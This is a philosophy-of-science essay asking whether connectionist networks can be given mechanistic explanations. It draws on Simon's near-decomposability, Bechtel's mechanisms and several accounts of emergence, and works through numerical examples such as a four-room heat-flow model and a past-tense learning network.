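# Can connectionist networks give mechanistic explanations? Emergence, near-decomposability and intelligibility

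## Connectionist networks, mechanisms and the problem between them

A connectionist network, or neural network, is a system of simple units that pass activity to one another through weighted connections. Psychologists use these networks to model how people recognise words, remember and speak, and engineers use them for practical work. Since the late 1980s, philosophers of science have disagreed about how to explain what a network does. Biologists and psychologists usually explain a complicated system by dividing it into parts and finding out what each part contributes. But in many networks, no single unit performs a recognisable part of the task. The interesting behaviour in these networks is a systemic property, which the whole network has but no unit has alone.

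### Units, weights and learning

Every unit has a level of activity, often a number between 0 and 1. Every connection has a weight, the number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. A positive weight excites the receiving unit and a negative weight inhibits it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the usual arithmetic: the influence of unit *i* on unit *u* is the activity of *i* times the weight between them. Unit *u* adds up all the influences that reach it and turns the total into its own activity by means of an activation function *f*:

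$$a_u = f\left(\sum_i a_i w_{iu}\right)$$

The simplest activation function is a threshold. Suppose a unit switches on only when its total input exceeds 0.65, and two input units feed it through weights of 0.4 each. One active input gives a total of 0.4, which leaves the unit off, and two give 0.8, which turns it on, so the unit computes "and". With a threshold of 0.3, it would compute "or". The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that networks of such units can carry out logical calculations. Many later networks use a smooth S-shaped curve instead. Both functions are nonlinear, meaning that equal changes in the total do not always produce equal changes in the output. Without this nonlinearity, extra layers of units would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

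Even some very small problems need extra layers. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out in 1969 that a network with only an input and an output layer cannot compute "one or the other but not both". Adding hidden units between the two layers solves this. One hidden unit computes "or" and another computes "and", and they connect to the output unit (threshold 0.65 again) with weights of +0.7 and −0.7 respectively. The output unit then comes on only when "or" is active and "and" is not. It is easy to say what each hidden unit in this network is for, because someone chose its weights by hand for that purpose.

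Nobody does this for networks of any size. Two fully connected layers of 100 units already have 10,000 weights, so researchers leave the job to a learning rule that makes many small changes. The delta rule compares an output unit's activity with the activity it should have had, and changes each incoming weight by

learning rate × (desired activity − actual activity) × activity of the sending unit.

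With a learning rate of 0.1, a desired activity of 1, an actual activity of 0.4 and a fully active sending unit, the weight goes up by 0.06. This calculation doesn't work for hidden units, because nobody knows what their activity should have been. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a generalised rule, better known as backpropagation. It works backwards from the output, calculates how much each hidden unit contributed to the total error, and adjusts the weights leading into it accordingly. The researcher specifies only the correct outputs, and each hidden unit ends up responding to whatever happened to reduce the error.

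Adele Abrahamsen and William Bechtel, in *Phenomena and Mechanisms*, describe a network of this sort that Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman built in the early 1990s to turn verb stems into past-tense forms. It has 18 input units, 20 hidden units and 20 output units. The stems are invented words of three sounds, and six input units code the features of each sound, such as whether it is a consonant and whether it is voiced. The network's representation of verbs is distributed, meaning that each verb is a pattern over all 18 input units and each unit takes part in the patterns for many verbs. The modellers gave meanings to the input units but not to the hidden units, whose activities are 20 unlabelled numbers.

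The older, rule-based account of the past tense has one process that adds "-ed" to regular verbs and a separate one that looks up irregular forms such as "gave" in memory. In the first connectionist model, which Rumelhart and James McClelland published in 1986, the same units and weights produce the past tense of every verb. The network also went through a phase like the one in which children who used to say "went" start saying "goed". Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected that the modellers had changed the training input abruptly and that the network did worse than children do, and later models met only some of these criticisms. Whether children form the past tense this way is therefore still in dispute, but the model showed that a network can handle both kinds of verb without anyone building in a part for either.

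### Explaining by parts and their jobs

A mechanism is a set of organised parts whose operations and interactions together produce a phenomenon. In *Explanation*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen use the example of the heart. Its four chambers contract and relax, its four valves stop blood from flowing back, and it pumps only because these operations happen in the right places and in the right order. A mechanistic explanation describes the parts, what they do and how they fit together. Citing a law does not do this. The ideal gas law, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, describes how gases expand when heated but not why. Biologists seem to prefer mechanisms by a wide margin. Bechtel and Abrahamsen found 302 article titles containing "mechanism" and "protein synthesis", and none containing "law" and "protein synthesis".

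A mechanism differs from a heap in that its parts are organised. The mass of a sandpile is the sum of the masses of its grains, so swapping two grains doesn't change it, but swapping two parts of a clock stops the clock.

Scientists looking for a mechanism rely on two strategies. Decomposition means dividing a system into parts, or its activity into component tasks. Localization means assigning a component task to the part that carries it out. Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, illustrates both with the history of research on language. In 1861 Paul Broca attributed a single activity, articulate speech, to a single area in the frontal cortex. Many researchers thought he had found the area responsible for language in general, though he had not proposed that. In 1874 Carl Wernicke distinguished several language-related tasks and assigned them to different areas. Bechtel thinks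 it is often a good idea to start with an account that is too simple, because researchers can learn what to revise from the way it fails.

Later research often also finds feedback between the areas. Bechtel calls this an integrated system, in which the parts do different jobs but continually affect how the others do theirs. Language looks like such a system on Terrence Deacon's account, which Bechtel cites. Electrical stimulation close to the motor cortex disrupts the movements of speech, while stimulation further away begins to disrupt grammar and meaning. So the areas still do different things, even though they influence one another.

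Localization is easy to get wrong. Researchers usually damage or silence a part and see what the system can no longer do, but the effects of a part's absence may reveal little about its function. The psychologist Richard Gregory gave the example of a radio that hums when somebody removes a resistor. It would be silly to conclude that the resistor is a hum-suppressor. The opening chapters of Bechtel and Robert Richardson's book on scientific discovery, the first of them titled *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*, repeat the warning. They add that a part, in the relevant sense, may be scattered through the system as long as something really does perform the task, which matters a good deal for networks.

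### Three claims that conflict

Put the two subjects together and three claims, each plausible alone, turn out to be inconsistent:

1. A mechanistic explanation of what a system does assigns separate jobs to the system's parts.
2. The parts of many connectionist networks, namely their units, have no separate jobs.
3. What those networks do has a mechanistic explanation all the same.

Bechtel makes the claim about jobs almost word for word in his 1997 paper: a model is mechanistic because it identifies components and makes them responsible for specific tasks. The claim that units lack separate jobs is based on how networks learn and represent. It covers "many" networks because some do divide the work. In 1991, Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and Andrew Barto trained a system of three small networks and a fourth that chose between them. During training, one network took over locating a letter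 and another took over identifying it.

Bechtel has also claimed that the networks have mechanistic explanations. Abrahamsen and Bechtel write that connectionist networks are mechanisms because they have organised parts and operations, though they grant that the parts are much more alike and much finer-grained than those of a rule-based model. The chapter on networks in his earlier book with Richardson ends with a more bluntly titled section, "Mechanistic Explanations without Functional Decomposition and Localization", according to the contents list at AbeBooks. That heading and the 1997 definition seem incompatible, unless "mechanistic" changed its meaning in between or a network has parts other than its units.

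Van Gelder (1991) drew the opposite conclusion in *Connectionism and Dynamical Explanation*, arguing that explaining a network part by part is of little help. He argued that connectionists instead treat the activities of all the units at a given moment as one point in a space of possible states, and explain the network's behaviour by the path that point follows. The quantities in such an explanation need not correspond to parts. Van Gelder compared them to a car engine's revolutions per minute, which a mechanic cannot remove the way he could remove the carburettor. He allowed that a part-by-part explanation might also show why the path runs as it does, but thought the explanation in terms of paths was good without it.

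The outcome also matters to psychologists. If nobody can explain mechanistically how the past-tense network produces its answers, then the network is a poor mechanistic explanation of how people produce theirs.

The philosophical argument developed alongside the networks. Interest in connectionism collapsed after Minsky and Papert's criticisms and revived in 1986 with backpropagation and a two-volume collection of models by Rumelhart, McClelland and their colleagues. Van Gelder's paper followed in 1991 and Bechtel and Richardson's *Discovering Complexity* in 1993. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* counts that book as the earliest clear statement of the new philosophy of mechanisms, so the philosophers who made mechanism respectable again faced the difficult case of connectionist networks from the start. McClelland (2010) still suggested that the greatest achievements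 of human cognition may be largely emergent, arising from simpler processes that do not themselves handle symbols. Few researchers now call themselves connectionists, but connectionist techniques are used almost everywhere. Today's language models are also neural networks trained by backpropagation, with billions of weights where the past-tense network had hundreds, and the same three claims can be made about them.

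### What "mysterious" might mean

Someone who hears that a network's behaviour belongs to the whole and not to any particular unit may well call it mysterious. "Mysterious" could mean at least three things here.

Calling a network's behaviour emergent could mean that the behaviour is an extra ingredient, over and above the units and their connections, that appears when the network is complete. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this kind of emergence "spooky" and contrasts it with the ordinary higher-level causes that mechanists accept. It could also mean that the behaviour cannot be derived from the parts, even by someone who knew every unit, weight and input. Or it could mean that the behaviour can be derived, but no person can follow the derivation. These three meanings need to be kept separate, because an argument against the extra ingredient does not make the derivation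 easier to follow.

The past-tense network shows how different having a derivation can be from being able to follow it. Its three layers have 760 connections between them (18 × 20 plus 20 × 20), and a computer derives the network's answer from the weights every time it runs. A patient person could do the same sums on paper, check each of them, and still have no idea why this stem got that ending or what the network would do with a slightly different one. Following a derivation, in the sense that matters here, means understanding it well enough to answer these questions.

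There is some evidence about how complex a system people can understand. Mary Hegarty found in 1992 that people reasoning about simple pulley systems work out the motion of one pulley at a time, although the real pulleys all move together, and that they find it considerably harder to reason backwards through the system than forwards. Bechtel and Abrahamsen add that when many components keep changing one another, people lose track of some of the changes, which is why scientists turn to computer simulations. On Bechtel and Richardson's reading of the psychology of judgment, people have great difficulty with more than a few interacting variables. None of this research was about networks, but a layer of 20 hidden units that all affect every output has well over a few, and someone who runs a simulation that tracks them all may still not understand why the network behaves as it does.

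## Near-decomposability: when a system can be studied part by part

People do understand some systems that have thousands of parts. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon argued that this is often possible because the parts fall into groups that affect one another only weakly, so a person can study one group at a time. He called such systems nearly decomposable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the essay among the sources of the new philosophy of mechanisms. Near-decomposability also offers a way to ask how far a connectionist network is from the systems that scientists know how to study part by part.

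### The short run and the long run

Simon's definition of near-decomposability has two conditions. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, each subsystem depends on the others only through an aggregate of their internal states, such as a total or average.

His example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between the rooms are good but imperfect insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose the cubicles all start at different temperatures. A few hours later, the cubicles within any one room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. A few days later, the whole building has nearly one temperature. Once the temperatures within each room have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the rest of the process.

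Simon wrote the heat flow as a matrix, a square table in which each entry gives the rate at which heat passes between two cubicles. If the table lists the cubicles room by room, the large entries fall in square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is at most a small number ε. Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, had already shown that such a nearly decomposable system acts like a set of independent subsystems, one for each block, combined with an aggregate system that has a single variable for each block.

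A building with four rooms is small enough to work out in full. The rooms stand in a row and have equal heat capacities. Heat passes at rate 1 between rooms 1 and 2 and between rooms 3 and 4, but at rate ε between the two pairs. If *T* is the list of the four temperatures, then

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \left[\begin{pmatrix}-1&1&0&0\\1&-1&0&0\\0&0&-1&1\\0&0&1&-1\end{pmatrix}+\varepsilon\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&-1&1&0\\0&1&-1&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\right]T$$

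The first matrix describes two pairs with no heat passing between them, and the second adds the leak.

Any set of starting temperatures is the building's average plus a mixture of three patterns, each of which fades at its own rate without changing shape. The pattern (1, −1, −1, 1) fades at rate 2 whatever ε is, because rooms 2 and 3 stay equally warm and no heat crosses the middle wall. The other two patterns have the form (*a*, *b*, −*b*, −*a*). Substituting this form into the equation gives *r*² − 2(1 + ε)*r* + 2ε = 0 for the rate *r*, so the two rates are 1 + ε ± √(1 + ε²).

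With ε = 0.01, the three rates are about 0.00995, 2 and 2.01. Temperature differences within a pair halve roughly every 0.35 units of time, while the difference between the pairs takes about 70 units to halve. With ε = 1, the rates are 0.586, 2 and 3.414, so the slowest process is no longer far slower than the others. The table gives the temperatures of rooms 1 to 4 when one room starts at 40 degrees and the others start at 0.

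| ε | Time | Room 1 starts hot | Room 2 starts hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 | 19.9, 19.7, 0.3, 0.2 | 19.7, 19.7, 0.4, 0.3 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 13.7, 13.7, 6.3, 6.3 | 13.7, 13.7, 6.3, 6.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 21.0, 12.4, 4.9, 1.8 | 12.4, 13.5, 9.2, 4.9 |

With the small leak, the first pair has settled near 20 degrees by time 3, and the second pair has hardly warmed up. By time 100, the temperatures are the same to a tenth of a degree whichever room started hot. Only the first pair's average has affected the second pair, as the long-run condition requires. With ε = 1, the second pair averages 3.3 degrees at time 1 if room 1 started hot and 7.1 degrees if room 2 did, so the first pair's average is not enough to predict the second pair's temperature.

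The same example shows how much accuracy we lose by studying the parts separately. If we treat each pair as one big room, we predict that the difference between the pairs fades at rate ε. This prediction is within about half a percent of the true rate for ε = 0.01, but about 70% too fast for ε = 1. As Simon pointed out, how small ε has to be depends on how accurate an answer we want.

### Finding the blocks

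Simon admitted that nearly decomposable systems are extremely rare among all conceivable systems, but he thought they were common in nature. Covalent bonds, which hold the atoms of a molecule together, typically have energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, while hydrogen bonds have about 10. A chemist who ignores everything weaker than a covalent bond is left with separate molecules. In the economy, the price of a commodity depends mostly on a few other prices and quantities, but consumers have strong links with almost every industry, so Simon had to loosen his definition to allow for those links.

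The groups in most networks are not as easy to see as the walls in the building, so researchers have to find them first. Yang (2025), in *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture*, suggests sorting the interactions by order of magnitude, grouping the parts joined by the strongest ones, and treating each group as a single part at the next level. Yang acknowledges that deciding where one order of magnitude ends and the next begins is partly a judgment about the subject matter. Two people could therefore divide the same network differently.

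*Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks* (Yu, Delvenne and colleagues, 2020) raises a more basic difficulty. The original theory requires every part to belong to exactly one group, and every group to settle internally before much leaks out of any of them. There is little reason to expect such uniformity in large, irregular networks. Yu and colleagues therefore score one group at a time, using a hypothetical walker that moves at random along the connections. A group scores well if the walker's position soon stops depending on where in the group it started, but the walker rarely leaves. Groups may overlap, and some parts may belong to none.

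They tried this on a standard model of a power grid made of three identical smaller grids with a few links between them. The three grids scored between 0.75 and 0.81 out of 1, and two arbitrary pieces of the same network scored 0.61 and 0.65. When they replaced one of the three grids with a single variable, the simulation stayed close to the full version, but replacing an arbitrary piece made it much worse.

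*Simon on complexity* (2013), a commentary on the later edition of Simon's book, treats nonlinearity as a problem for near-decomposability. In a network of threshold units, for example, a connection with a small weight can have a large effect. Suppose a unit switches on when its input exceeds 0.65, and a weak connection from another group brings it 0.1. The weak connection makes no difference if the unit's own group supplies 0.2, but it turns the unit on if that group supplies 0.6. The power grid is an encouraging case because it is nonlinear too, as connectionist networks are. However, Yu and colleagues could use a linear method on the grid because its behaviour is nearly linear when it stays close to a steady, synchronised state, and a network of threshold units may have no such state.

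### The watchmakers

Simon explained the abundance of nearly decomposable systems with a parable. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of about 1,000 parts each. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora first makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger one, and ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

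Suppose the chance of an interruption is 1 in 100 for each part added. Tempus then finishes about 44 of every million watches he starts, while Hora finishes nine out of ten subassemblies. Hora needs 111 subassemblies for each watch, but Simon calculated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long. That is too high even on Simon's assumptions, because he counted only five parts' work for each of Hora's attempts, when most run to ten. The correct figure is about 2,000, though Simon warned readers not to take his number seriously.

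Simon argued that complex forms evolve much faster if there are stable intermediate forms on the way. The forms that have had time to evolve will therefore mostly be hierarchies, by which he meant systems whose subsystems have subsystems of their own. Parts can come together at random, without a watchmaker, as long as the stable combinations last.

One objection is that watches do not reproduce and evolution does not put finished components together one after another. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, trace it to Bechtel and Stufflebeam (2001). Povich and Craver reply that this misses the point, which is about stability. If the parts of a system are nearly independent, one of them can be damaged or repaired without upsetting the rest. They cite research in which modular networks, with many connections inside each group and few between groups, held up better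 than other networks when random attacks removed pieces of them.

This is a good reply, but it changes the argument. Simon calculated how long a complex form takes to arise, while the reply is about how well it survives once it exists. Either argument gives a reason to expect near-decomposability in living things, but neither establishes it in any particular case. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (Schierwagen, 2018) recounts that around 1970 the biologist Richard Levins described evolved systems of the opposite kind, whose subsystems have evolved together and "are not even obviously separable".

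The parable gives even less reason to expect separate blocks in trained networks. Backpropagation adjusts all the weights together in small steps, and a researcher who has to interrupt training can save the weights and resume later. Interruptions therefore don't destroy unfinished work, as they do for Tempus, so training doesn't need Hora's method. Resistance to damage would favour separate blocks only if training involved some sort of damage, but the basic learning rule just reduces the error.

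### What might escape understanding

Near-decomposability also saves work for the person studying a system. In Simon's example, someone who studies the relations between two nations doesn't need to know how each citizen of one gets on with each citizen of the other. Simon added that important systems that are complex but not hierarchical may to a large extent "escape our observation and our understanding", because analysing them would involve more individual interactions than people can remember or calculate. He did not settle whether people understand the world because it is hierarchical, or whether it looks hierarchical because they miss the parts that are not. The watchmaker argument persuaded him that the first explanation was at least half the truth.

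Developers can observe a trained network because they have every weight on file and a computer to do the calculations. If Simon's worry applies to the network, it applies only to understanding it.

Rathkopf (2015), in *Network Representation & Complex Systems*, is more optimistic about systems that cannot be divided up. He calls a system non-decomposable if the behaviour of any part, even over a short time, depends on the behaviour of many other parts. His main example is a disease spreading through a network of contacts. Nobody can predict what will happen to a cluster of three healthy people by studying the cluster alone, because what happens to them depends immediately on whether their contacts outside the cluster are infected.

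Yet scientists can explain something about the epidemic as a whole. In 1998 Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz simulated a ring of people, each in contact with their nearest neighbours, and then redirected some of the contacts to people chosen at random. A very small proportion of these long-range contacts was enough to make the disease spread much more easily, although most people's contacts still knew one another. The proportion of long-range contacts, a single number that describes the pattern of the whole network, explains the change.

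So even when a system is hard to divide into parts, it can have an explanation that people understand. But this explanation covers a general feature of epidemics, and Rathkopf grants that the model alone could not predict the course of a particular epidemic. People who study a past-tense network often want to know something specific, such as why it gave a certain verb a certain ending, and they are unlikely to learn this from a number that describes the whole network.

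### From aggregates to integrated systems

Bechtel and Richardson turned Simon's idea into a scale. Baxendale, in a doctoral thesis on levels of organisation, summarises it as three kinds of system. Aggregative systems, such as a heap of sand, are simply decomposable because the whole is just its parts added together. The philosopher William Wimsatt has worked out exact tests for whether a system is aggregative. Component systems, like Simon's building, are nearly decomposable. Integrated systems are only minimally decomposable because their parts constantly affect one another.

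Schierwagen describes the same scale as a continuum but calls the integrated end non-decomposable. Baxendale's "minimally" fits Bechtel's use of "integrated" better, because researchers have learned a good deal about the brain's language areas, Bechtel's example of an integrated system, by studying them one at a time.

A densely connected network is at least at the integrated end of the range. In the past-tense network, changing one input unit changes the total input to every hidden unit and, through them, to every output unit. If the network is split into two parts, each with half of every layer, 380 of its 760 connections run between the parts. Povich and Craver say that regular networks of simple nodes have nothing nearly decomposable between the single nodes and the whole.

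Such networks arguably belong beyond the integrated end, because the parts of an integrated system have different jobs and the units of many networks do not. The arrangement of *Discovering Complexity* suggests that Bechtel and Richardson saw it this way. Its chapter "Integrated Mechanisms" is in a part on elaborating mechanisms, while its chapter on networks is in a later part, "Emergent Mechanism".

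But the wiring alone doesn't determine how decomposable a network is. If training left the 380 crossing weights close to zero, the past-tense network would consist of two nearly independent halves, even though its diagram would look the same. We therefore have to measure where a particular trained network falls on the scale. Simon's conditions also need some adapting, because they apply most directly to networks in which activity keeps circulating. Activity in the past-tense network passes from input to output once and stops, so there is no long-run behavior for the long-run condition to describe.

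### Weak coupling and separate jobs

Simon's conditions concern how strongly a system's parts affect one another, whereas the dispute about networks is over whether the parts have separate functions. A system's parts can interact weakly without having separate functions, or have separate functions while interacting strongly.

The 20 hidden units of the past-tense network have no connections to one another, so none of them affects the others while the network computes an answer. By Simon's standard, they are as independent as parts can be. But every output unit responds to the combined input from all 20, so nobody can tell how one hidden unit affects a verb's ending without knowing what the others are doing.

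Simon's example of a safe, which he uses for another purpose, illustrates the same point. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, and turning one dial does not move the others. Normally, a thief cannot tell whether one dial is right until the other nine are right too, and would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty, so that each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500. The dials turn independently in both cases, but the thief can find their settings one at a time only if they click.

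The heart is the reverse case. Its chambers are tightly coupled, since each ventricle can pump out only the blood it receives from the chamber above, but they have different, well-known jobs. Schierwagen adds that jobs and physical parts need not match one to one, since one part may have several jobs.

White (2016), in *Decomposing complexity*, argues that near-decomposability is also the wrong test of whether scientists can study parts in isolation. Biochemists often work out how a chemical pathway behaves by studying its components separately, and Bechtel and Richardson thought they were assuming the pathway is nearly decomposable. White thinks Bechtel and Richardson made too much of feedback and nonlinearity, and that the biochemists instead need each component to obey the same causal laws inside the pathway as in isolation. White adds that real pathways may often fail this test, because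 their components behave differently in different surroundings.

The units of a connectionist network can easily be studied in isolation. Given the same inputs and weights, a unit computes the same weighted sum and applies the same activation function whether it is alone or in a network of millions. Someone who has studied the units separately therefore knows every law that the network's activity follows, but may still be unable to say what role any unit plays in the network.

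## Emergence: which of its meanings fit a network

Connectionists often call the behaviour of their networks emergent. Philosophers define this word in several ways, at least one of which conflicts with mechanistic explanation, so it matters which definitions a network meets.

### How connectionists use the word

McClelland applies the word "emergence" widely, to honeycombs, cities, the rules of grammar and the stages of child development. He starts from a common definition of emergent properties as simply systemic properties. His examples from psychology show more clearly what he means.

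In McClelland and Rumelhart's 1981 model of reading, every familiar word has its own unit. When the network receives a made-up but pronounceable word, the units for many similar words become partly active, and together they make its letters easier to recognise. The network therefore favours strings that look like English, although nobody gave it any spelling rules. McClelland counts this as only a first step towards emergence, because single units still stand for single words.

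He finds the full version in networks where no unit stands for the thing in question. In John Hopfield's 1982 memory network, a memory is a state that the whole network settles into. Rumelhart soon used a similar network to model people's knowledge of rooms. Its units stood for features such as an oven or a bed, and its weights reflected how often those features occurred together in rooms that he and his secretary knew. When the units for an oven and a sink were switched on, the network settled into a pattern typical of a kitchen, though it had no unit for kitchens.

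McClelland makes a similar claim about development. In 1989 he trained a network on a task given to children, who predict which side of a balance scale will go down. The network learned in spurts that resembled developmental stages, even though its learning rule made only small changes. He acknowledges that this model is still controversial.

In all these cases, "emergent" mainly means "not built in". Rumelhart did not build a kitchen unit into his network, and McClelland did not build stages into his. Both still thought that the explanation lay in the units and weights.

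### Properties that only the whole has

Stephan (2004), in *Phenomenal Emergence*, attributes this sense of the word to Rumelhart and McClelland, among others, and breaks it down into three theses:

1. **Physical monism.** Systems with emergent properties consist only of physical parts.
2. **Systemic properties.** An emergent property is one that the system has and none of its parts has.
3. **Synchronic determination.** A system's properties depend, by natural law, on the properties and arrangement of its parts. Two systems cannot differ in their systemic properties unless they also differ in their parts or arrangement.

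The first thesis rules out souls and vital forces. Anyone who denies the third must accept, for example, that an object could have the same atoms as a diamond, in the same arrangement, and yet not be hard.

Four cases help to show what this definition and the stricter ones include:

- the mass of a 3-kilogram heap of sand
- a gear with 20 teeth driving a gear with 40 teeth
- a pattern in John Conway's Game of Life
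- a trained network whose weights we know, such as the past-tense network

The Game of Life takes place on a grid of cells that are on or off. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off comes on if exactly three of its neighbours are on. All other cells are off at the next step. One well-known pattern, the glider, has five cells on and reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal.

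The heap's mass does not meet Stephan's definition, because every grain has mass too. No grain has a mass of 3 kilograms, but his second thesis is about general properties, such as having a mass, not particular values. The other three cases do meet the definition, because no single gear, cell or unit does what the whole does. The pair of gears halves the speed of rotation, the glider travels across the grid although no cell moves, and the network turns verb stems into past tenses.

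Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, calls a property of this kind nominally emergent and points out that it takes very little to have one. The individual points on a circle have no shape, so being a circle is nominally emergent. But anyone who knows that all the points are equally far from a centre can work out at once that they form a circle. Boogerd, Bruggeman and colleagues (2005), including Stephan, also find the three theses too weak to be useful in *Emergence and Its Place in Nature*.

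### When the whole is not a sum

Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, approaches emergence from the opposite side. He asks when a property of a system is a mere aggregate of its parts' properties, and sets four conditions:

1. **Swapping parts.** The property stays the same when we rearrange the parts or exchange them for equivalent ones.
2. **Changing size.** Adding or removing parts changes at most the amount of the property, not its kind.
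3. **Taking apart and reassembling.** The property stays the same when we divide the system into groups of parts and put the groups back together.
4. **Linearity.** The parts do not help or hinder one another in ways that affect the property.

A property that fails any of the conditions is emergent to that extent. Because a property may meet the conditions under one way of dividing the system but not another, a true aggregate has to meet them under every physically possible division. Very few properties do, and mass is the only one among the examples in Wimsatt's table. Volume fails because salt and water take up less room mixed than they did separately.

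The gears fail the first condition. If they swap places, so that the larger drives the smaller, the pair doubles the rotation speed instead of halving it. The glider fails too, because moving one of its five cells usually destroys it.

The small network that computes "one or the other but not both" fails all four conditions. If we swap its "or" and "and" units but leave the outgoing weights of +0.7 and −0.7 in place, the output unit never comes on. If we remove the "and" unit, the network computes plain "or". If we split the network in two, giving each hidden unit its own output unit, one half computes "or" and the other never responds, so combining their answers gives plain "or". Finally, the "and" unit counteracts the "or" unit, which is why the network works.

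Yet this network is easy to explain, and both its hidden units have obvious roles. A system can therefore fail Wimsatt's conditions even when its parts have separate roles.

Whether a larger network meets the first condition depends on what we count as a part. If all the hidden units have the same activation function and threshold, swapping two of them while leaving the connections in place makes no difference, because the units differ only in their connections. Swapping two unequal weights usually does. The network's arrangement, in Wimsatt's sense, lies almost entirely in its weights.

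Wimsatt warns that idealisation can make a system look more like an aggregate than it is. His example is a chain of amplifiers. If each one multiplies its input by a fixed amount, their order does not affect the output. But real amplifiers have limited power. Suppose one doubles its input but cannot put out more than 10 volts, while another multiplies by five and has a much higher limit. A 3-volt signal that passes through the doubling amplifier first becomes 6 volts and then 30. In the other order, it becomes 15 volts and then only 10. An S-shaped activation function levels off in the same way, so testing a network only with weak inputs may make its units look more independent than they are.

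All of this is compatible with mechanistic explanation. Wimsatt thinks that emergence, as most scientists understand it, is the usual result of explaining a system by a mechanism. He mentions the electronic oscillator, made of a coil, a capacitor and a resistor connected to a voltage source. None of these parts oscillates alone, but engineers can calculate the circuit's frequency from their properties and how they are connected. For Wimsatt, the oscillator is therefore both emergent and reducible to its parts.

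### Working it out step by step

Wimsatt's test puts a pair of gears in the same class as a network with billions of weights. Bedau's weak emergence separates such cases by how hard it is to derive the whole's properties from its parts. A weakly emergent property follows from the states of the parts, the rules for their interactions and any outside inputs, but we can derive it only by simulating the interactions step by step, because there is no short cut such as a simple formula.

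We can predict how far the gears will turn without following each tooth. After a million turns of the small gear, the large one has turned half a million times. We can also predict that a lone glider in the Game of Life will be 1,000 cells further along its diagonal after 4,000 steps. Other patterns in the game are much less predictable. The R-pentomino also starts with five cells on, but people learned by running it that it takes 1,103 steps to settle down. Since some patterns in the game can carry out any computation, no short cut can predict the behavior of all of them.

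The past-tense network is harder to classify. It can be simulated quickly, because it produces an answer in two rounds of sums, but something simpler than the sums might give the same answers. If the network has learned to add "-ed" to almost every unfamiliar stem, then that rule predicts most of its behaviour without reference to the weights. Stems that resemble irregular verbs may still require the full calculation. So some of a network's behaviour can be weakly emergent while the rest is not. We cannot tell which is which just by having the weights, and failing to find a short cut does not prove that none exists.

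The results of training are better candidates for weak emergence, since researchers ordinarily find out a network's final weights by training it. McClelland notes that a modeller can specify the starting weights, the learning rule and all the training data, and still not be able to describe the result concisely.

Stephan discusses a more extreme kind of unpredictability, which comes from chaos. His example is the rule that repeatedly replaces a number *x* with μ*x*(1 − *x*). With μ = 4, the starting values 0.3 and 0.3001 lead to about 0.55 and 0.15 after 12 rounds. If a new structure forms according to a law like this, Stephan counts it as unpredictable in principle, at least for creatures like us, who never know the starting values exactly. But he adds that its properties can still be fully reducible to its parts. Training a network on a computer is more predictable in one respect, because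 the starting weights have a limited number of digits. Anyone who has all the digits, the training examples and their order can in principle repeat the training exactly.

Weak emergence is compatible with mechanistic explanation, since the simulation consists only of the parts and their interactions. But it may rule out a short explanation.

### Strong emergence and Broad's test

A strongly emergent property could not be derived even in principle from complete knowledge of the parts and their arrangement. Stephan forms a strong version of emergence by adding a fourth thesis, irreducibility, to his original three. Bedau describes a strongly emergent whole as having causal powers that its parts' powers do not explain and that can affect the parts. He sees no evidence that strong emergence plays any role in contemporary science.

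Most discussions of emergence go back to the philosopher C. D. Broad. In 1925 he called the characteristic properties of a whole emergent if they "cannot, even in theory, be deduced from the most complete knowledge" of its parts in isolation or in other wholes. The deduction may also use knowledge of how the parts are arranged in the whole. Broad thought table salt might be an example because, as far as anyone knew, its behaviour did not follow from studies of sodium, chlorine and their other compounds. Quantum mechanics has since explained chemical bonding, so chemistry no longer provides good examples.

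Boogerd and colleagues point out that such a deduction can fail at either of two steps. The first is to work out how the parts will behave in this whole from how they behave elsewhere. The second is to work out the property of the whole from how the parts behave in it. They call a failure at the first step horizontal emergence and a failure at the second vertical emergence.

Vertical emergence would rule out mechanistic explanation, because even complete knowledge of what the parts do in the whole would not explain the property. Stephan treats consciousness as a separate case because the felt quality of an experience does not seem to be definable by what any part does, so the second step might fail there. Producing a past tense, by contrast, consists in having certain activities in the output units, which follow from the weights and the input. If the whole network had some further power over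 its units, a unit's activity would sometimes differ from the value that its inputs and activation function give. An engineer who saw such a difference in a network running on a computer would look for a fault.

### Can a property be emergent and still have a mechanism?

Boogerd and colleagues argue that horizontal emergence is real, common in living cells and compatible with mechanistic explanation. If the parts' behaviour in the whole does not follow from their behaviour in simpler wholes, neither do the properties of the whole, which makes those properties emergent by Broad's test. Biologists can still explain them in full once they know how the parts behave in the whole.

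Whether a property counts as emergent depends on what knowledge we may use to deduce it. If we could use only knowledge of the parts in isolation, almost everything would be emergent. Even the weight of a sand pile would count, because deducing it from the weights of the grains requires knowing that weights add up. If we could use knowledge of larger systems that contain the one in question, nothing would be emergent, because an explanation of the larger system would already include it. Allowing knowledge of equally complex systems causes much the same problem, since some of them will be nearly identical to the one in question. Besides knowledge of the parts, the authors therefore allow only knowledge of simpler wholes.

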